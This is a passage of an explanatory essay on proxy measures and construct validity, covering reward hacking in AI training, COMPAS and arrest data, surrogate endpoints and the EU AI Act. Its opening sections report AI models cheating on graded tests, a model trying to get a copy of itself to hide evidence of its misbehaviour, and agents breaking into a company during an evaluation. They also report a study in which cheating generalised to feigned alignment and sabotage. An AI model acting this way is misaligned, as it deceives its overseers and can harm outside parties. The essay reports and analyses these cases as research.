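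METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI can detect and report this behaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, since OpenAI reported a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Less visible cheating could therefore mean either that training had worked or that it had taught the model to hide its cheating. METR says outsiders can't tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems.

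Cheating can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for shortcuts may learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task, and may apply it elsewhere. Anthropic tested a version of this idea in a study published in November 2025. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments that the company had used for its products. The model learned to cheat. It also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which the researchers had not trained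 it to do.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour continued when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating fixed this, as did more varied safety training. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious.

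The study shows that a flawed grader can have effects beyond wrong scores. It doesn't show how often such effects arise on their own, because the researchers had supplied the information about cheating.

### Real gains and partial remedies

Preference training and automatic grading can still be useful. In the 2022 experiments, the true reward rose well above its starting point before it fell, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most of the benefit. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built caused no loss of true reward. When METR counted all the cheating it detected as failure, it still estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours. That suggests real ability, although the estimate is not robust and cheating that METR missed could have raised it.

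Larger reward models and more comparisons delay the peak. Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score only when the models agree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles, and other ways of being pessimistic about uncertain scores, reduce over-optimisation. The title of one study they cite says that ensembles "do not eliminate" it. This makes sense because reward models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes.

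In the 2022 experiments, the penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably increase the true reward at any given distance from that model. Its effect was mainly to stop training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh ratings during training looks more promising. The 2022 curves can be used to estimate roughly how much it could help. On the reinforcement-learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to a distance of 4 gives a true reward of about 1.2. Four runs of distance 1, each with a new reward model trained on the latest answers, give 1 each, or 4 in total. This assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the last. The researchers hadn't tested either assumption, and the formula must fail if the runs become too short.

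Automatic alarms are less dependable so far. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each system with a smaller one that people had already approved. Each detector did only slightly better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. Training a system to avoid setting off such an alarm would make the alarm another proxy that the system could learn to satisfy.

Graders may be easier to repair than reward models, because engineers can read a test and see what it requires. AI agents now reduce the work involved. In OpenAI's second audit, the human reviewers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and the agents tended to miss flaws rather than report false ones. Preference training has no equivalent of reading the test. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what raters like, but if the raters can't recognise an invented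 citation, they will reward it again.

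## Testing a proxy against the thing it stands for

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend, counts recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Nobody has a record of every crime a person commits, so its developers relied on arrests. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out seven tests of construct validity, drawn from political science, education and psychology, and uses COMPAS as an example.

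| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also track things it shouldn't? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? |
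| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure does not simply pass or fail.

### Re-arrest as a label for reoffending

Re-arrest has face validity as a measure of reoffending, since people who commit crimes do get arrested. But face validity is a weak test. According to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), it can rule out an implausible measure but can't show that a plausible one is valid.

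Arrest does worse on the content test, because police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured the second problem with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

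| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The true rates are probably lower, because police can make arrests only for crimes they know about. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police.

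Fogliato and colleagues found that White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, mainly because of where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. The researchers say there is ample evidence that arrest records exaggerate crime by Black people for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop.

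This is a failure of discriminant validity, because a label for reoffending shouldn't depend on which police force investigates. If one person in Nashville and one in Memphis each commit an assault that the police know about, the person in Nashville is twice as likely to be labelled a reoffender. A model trained on both cities' records would tend to underestimate the risk from people who resemble offenders in Memphis.

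The evidence on convergent validity is weaker than it first appears. Earlier studies compared arrests for violent crime with a national survey of victims and found roughly the same racial make-up of offenders in both. Some researchers concluded that violent arrests were an almost unbiased measure of offending. Fogliato and colleagues reply that a match on average can hide large differences between places and types of crime. Jacobs and Wallach add that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores based on arrests, which would give "a false sense of security".

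Accuracy on held-out data shows only how well a model forecasts re-arrest, which is different from predictive validity. To find out whether re-arrest tracks crime, researchers could check whether people who are re-arrested also admit to more crimes in confidential interviews. The Pathways to Desistance study interviewed young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, but Fogliato and colleagues warn against applying such results to older people or other places.

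A test of hypothesis validity can start from the common finding in criminology that most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commits more than 100 and has a low chance of arrest for each. Suppose one person commits a single crime with a 20% chance of arrest, and another commits 100 crimes with a 2% chance each. The second person commits 100 times as many crimes but is only about four times as likely to be arrested at least once (87% compared with 20%). A yes-or-no arrest label therefore hides most of the difference that criminologists expect to see.

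In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same chance of recidivism for both groups. Researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' recidivism rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach see the dispute as a disagreement about what fairness means. Both sides also used re-arrest as the measure of recidivism, so neither knew how often the scores were wrong about who committed new crimes.

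Jacobs and Wallach also claim that COMPAS "can only exacerbate racist policing practices" because it uses arrests. "Only" is too strong, given the figures for robbery and assault, although COMPAS also counts arrests for minor offences, where police have more discretion. Harmful consequences are a good reason not to use a measure, but they don't by themselves show that it is inaccurate. *Position* notes that consequential validity has "a very different focus" from the other tests.

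On this evidence, re-arrest works best for comparing people who commit the same kind of crime under the same police force. It is a poor label for comparing people across cities or types of crime.

### More labels and independent checks

Using several labels can help if each one covers something the others miss. Police arrest a much smaller share of known rapists than of people who commit aggravated assault, so a single label for "violent re-arrest" makes sex offenders look safer than they are. Fogliato and colleagues suggest tools that predict one type of crime, and such tools already exist for violence between partners. Separate tools would not remove the difference between Memphis and Nashville. Adding convictions as another label would not help much, because someone the police never catch won't be convicted.

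The best evidence for combining labels is still the relabelled health-care software, which used an index of health and cost.

An independent measure is most useful when developers keep it out of training. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test results as a proxy for good teaching. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Another teacher, Tim Clifford, who had taught for more than 26 years, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching was unlikely to have changed that much.

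The reviews were useful evidence about Wysocki because errors in a principal's judgment have different causes from errors in test scores. If the developers had trained the model to predict reviews, it could have learned to give high scores to whatever kind of teacher principals like, and agreement with the reviews would have been weaker evidence that its scores were right. But independent evidence also has to carry enough weight to change a decision, and Wysocki lost her job despite her reviews.

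Random audits produce labels for cases that nobody would otherwise have checked. Rotterdam's random sample showed how unrepresentative the rest of its welfare investigations were. An agency can also use an audit to estimate how many cases its model misses. Suppose a model leaves 20,000 claims unflagged, and investigators check 400 of them at random and find 12 cases of fraud. The best estimate is that the model missed 600 cases, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 1,000.

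The other 388 claimants in that sample were investigated for nothing, and that burden would usually be unacceptable when measuring crime. Police can't search homes at random to find out who has reoffended. Confidential surveys are the nearest substitute, but people can lie in them.

Developers of language models can keep some test questions hidden so that models can't memorise the answers. A hidden test still loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 400 hidden questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 55% by luck. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Reporting every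 version tested, or writing new questions for the final one, would reduce this problem.

Developers can also use a hidden evaluation to decide when to stop optimising, which the proxy score alone cannot show. They can train in small steps, check the model on an evaluation that isn't part of the reward, and stop when that score starts to fall. This method is only as reliable as the hidden evaluation, and checking the evaluation frequently gradually turns it into another target.

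### A drug that improved the proxy

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses step counts as an example of a proxy for health. Whether a higher count comes with better health depends on what raised it. Someone who walks more may become healthier, but someone who straps the step counter to a dog will not.

Medical researchers have a formal standard for this problem. They often want to know whether a treatment prevents deaths, but waiting for deaths can take years, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on a valid surrogate, researchers can conclude that it has no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa. With D for the treatment, his main condition is:

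P(Y\* | Y, D) = P(Y\* | Y)

A surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict that outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) became the standard warning against relying on an untested proxy. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats had responded to the drugs and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

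The extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs more than doubled the death rate, because they harmed patients in a way that the count of extra beats did not show. A strong correlation between a proxy and a goal is therefore not enough to justify acting on the proxy.

Re-arrest can mislead in the same way. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are on probation, and one is supervised more closely. In each group, 400 people reoffend, so closer supervision has no effect on crime. But officers catch 70% of reoffenders in the closely supervised group and 50% in the other. This produces 280 re-arrests in the first group and 200 in the second, so closer supervision appears to increase crime. Prentice's condition fails because the probability that someone with no re-arrest has reoffended depends on the group. It is 17% in the closely supervised group and 25% in the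 other.

The criterion is hard to meet, and researchers can check it only by measuring the true outcome in at least some trials. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts differently. Likewise, a proxy label validated for ranking patients or defendants may fail when someone uses it to judge a new programme.

### Two proposals from 2026

König and colleagues apply similar reasoning to research on large AI models. Training one is so expensive that researchers often test a change on a cheaper outcome. Let *a* be a change to how a model is trained, such as adding mathematical texts, and let ψ stand for everything else about the training. Write τ for the average effect of the change. A cheaper outcome, y′, is then a construct-valid substitute for the target outcome, y, if:

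τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ)

In the probation example, supervision raises re-arrest by eight percentage points without affecting reoffending, so re-arrest fails as a proxy for reoffending. A test whose scores are always five points too high would pass, because the error cancels when researchers compare scores with and without the change.

The definition is useful because it ties validity to a particular change. But it equates two effects, so they must be in the same units. One of the paper's examples replaces benchmark scores with a model's average prediction error, which would first need some conversion. König and colleagues also point to work that estimates a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions. These estimates fail for the best models, the ones developers most want to identify.

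König and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the target outcome measures the right thing. If researchers want to measure general reasoning ability and use the MMLU benchmark as the target, the equation can show whether a test that is easier to run can replace MMLU, but not whether MMLU measures reasoning.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, address that earlier step for measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Social scientists may measure a paper's novelty by how far its embedding is from those of earlier papers. Even if part of the embedding captured ideas (c) and a separate part captured topic and style (z), the squared distance between two papers would add them together:

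‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Suppose one paper differs from earlier work by 1 in ideas and 9 in topic, and another by 4 in ideas and 1 in topic, all in squared units. The first scores 10 in total and the second 5, so the paper with fewer new ideas looks twice as novel. In practice the two parts are also mixed. Li and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions or interventions, a model trained only on unlabelled text can't separate them, because many different mixtures fit the text equally well.

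The Construct Validity Protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list what could be confused with it, and collect examples that clearly do or do not have it. They then design the measure to reduce that confusion. For instance, they might have a language model rewrite a text without its claims to novelty, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. Finally, they report up to five "validity cards", which cover stability, agreement with an independent measure, separation from nuisance factors, differences between known groups, and prediction of outside outcomes.

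Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts in text. Eleven gave good evidence of reliability, but only one gave good evidence of convergent validity, and none did for discriminant validity. These results support the case for a protocol, but they depend on the reviewers' judgements, and Li and colleagues do not report whether independent coders would have agreed.

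Li and colleagues tried two of the cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. The score was fairly stable when they changed the embedding model and other settings. But a set of supposed nuisance features, based largely on which words appeared, explained about 78% of its variation. These features alone predicted human gratitude labels with an AU-ROC of 0.966, and adding the score raised that only to 0.983.

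That result is hard to interpret because the word "thanks" is itself a sign of gratitude. Removing everything related to word choice would remove much of what the researchers wanted to measure. The protocol can show that a score overlaps with vocabulary, but someone still has to decide how much of that overlap is a mistake.

### When every check is another proxy

A sceptic can object that none of these checks compares the proxy with the construct itself. Victims forget, offenders lie and investigators misjudge, so checking arrests against a survey only replaces one proxy with another. If every measure has to be validated against another, validation never ends.

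The best reply is that several imperfect measures can expose one another's errors. Suppose there are three measures of offending, each of which reflects actual offending plus an error, and the errors are independent. Write λ₁ for the correlation between the first measure and offending, and r₁₂ for the correlation between the first and second measures. Then r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂, and similarly for the other pairs, so:

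λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃

Researchers can use the correlations between three measures to estimate how good each one is, without needing a perfect measure. If the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.42, r₁₃ = 0.35 and r₂₃ = 0.30, the measures correlate 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with whatever they have in common. This is a quantitative version of Cronbach and Meehl's view that no single criterion has special authority.

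The reply fails when the measures share errors. Suppose the first two are arrests and convictions, which both depend on police work, and the third is confidential interviews, which do not. Shared errors might raise the correlation between arrests and convictions from 0.42 to 0.60. If the three measures' true correlations with offending are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the formula would overestimate the first two at 0.84 and 0.72 and underestimate the third at 0.42.

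Li and colleagues give a similar example from toxicity detection. A classifier may agree well with human raters because both wrongly treat African American dialect as toxic.

The calculation also can't identify what the measures have in common. If arrests, interviews and neighbours' complaints all partly reflect poverty, some of their agreement will be due to poverty. To judge whether the measures' errors are independent, researchers have to study how police work, interviews and complaints produce those errors, and their conclusions could also be wrong.

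The objection shows that no check is final, but some checks are much better than others. A victim survey can reveal that police in one city miss more crimes than police in another, which a second set of police records might not. The reply is weakest for contested concepts such as fairness, where two measures may disagree because their designers mean different things, even if neither measure contains an error.

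### Whether to act on predictions at all

An official may need more than a valid label to decide what to do, but in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued that many important policy decisions require only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, but not what causes rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement. A patient who will soon die of something else goes through a painful recovery and has little time to benefit, so predicting death could help doctors choose whom to operate on.

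In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply that few real decisions resemble the umbrella example. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the health-care software Impact Pro.

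Wang and colleagues make seven objections, including mismatched labels, strategic behaviour and the difficulty of challenging a decision. In bail cases, a prediction can also affect the outcome, and they cite research that a higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. They also describe the Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool built from 1.5 million cases. In some places that used it, violent recidivism was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its cut-offs led courts to detain too many people.

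Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. But they had picked eight especially consequential systems, and some of the evidence was circumstantial because developers disclosed so little. In a February 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" and argued that developers should have to justify using it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they instead claim that such systems "fail on [their] own terms".

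Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives have problems too. Human judgement can be inconsistent and biased, and officials rarely test their written rules. They also point out that simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. These formulas are easier to understand and challenge, but one that predicts re-arrest has the same faulty label as COMPAS.

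The case for prediction is strongest when the decision doesn't affect the outcome and the records show the outcome itself. Rain meets both conditions. Death after surgery is well recorded, but the operation can affect it, and a patient who survives may still be in pain. Re-arrest, used as a measure of reoffending, meets neither condition, because detention changes what people do and the police miss many crimes.

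Wang and colleagues also report that they found no problem where the best intervention could be chosen without causal modelling. That is a demanding standard, since a prediction can improve a decision without identifying the best intervention. A city with time to inspect 100 buildings may do better by starting with those most likely to have faults. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense when a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom and nobody has validated the label. But an agency that rejects a model should also have to show that its existing process works better, which Amsterdam could not do when it went back to its caseworkers.

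### The European rule on stating assumptions

Article 10(2)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to formulate their assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The Act lists some law enforcement tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk. A developer that trained such a tool on arrests would have to state that it was using arrests to represent crime.

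This modest requirement is useful because it applies while developers are still preparing the data, whereas the ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores depended on how lenders used them. But the clause doesn't require developers to test the assumption against independent evidence. Other parts of Article 10 require them to look for possible biases and to use relevant data with as few errors as possible. A regulator could read those duties as covering a bad proxy, though the article doesn't mention proxies.

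The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law delayed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, which also covers hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not require a European army that built a system like Lavender, or an intelligence agency that built its own courier detector, to state what its labels were supposed to measure.
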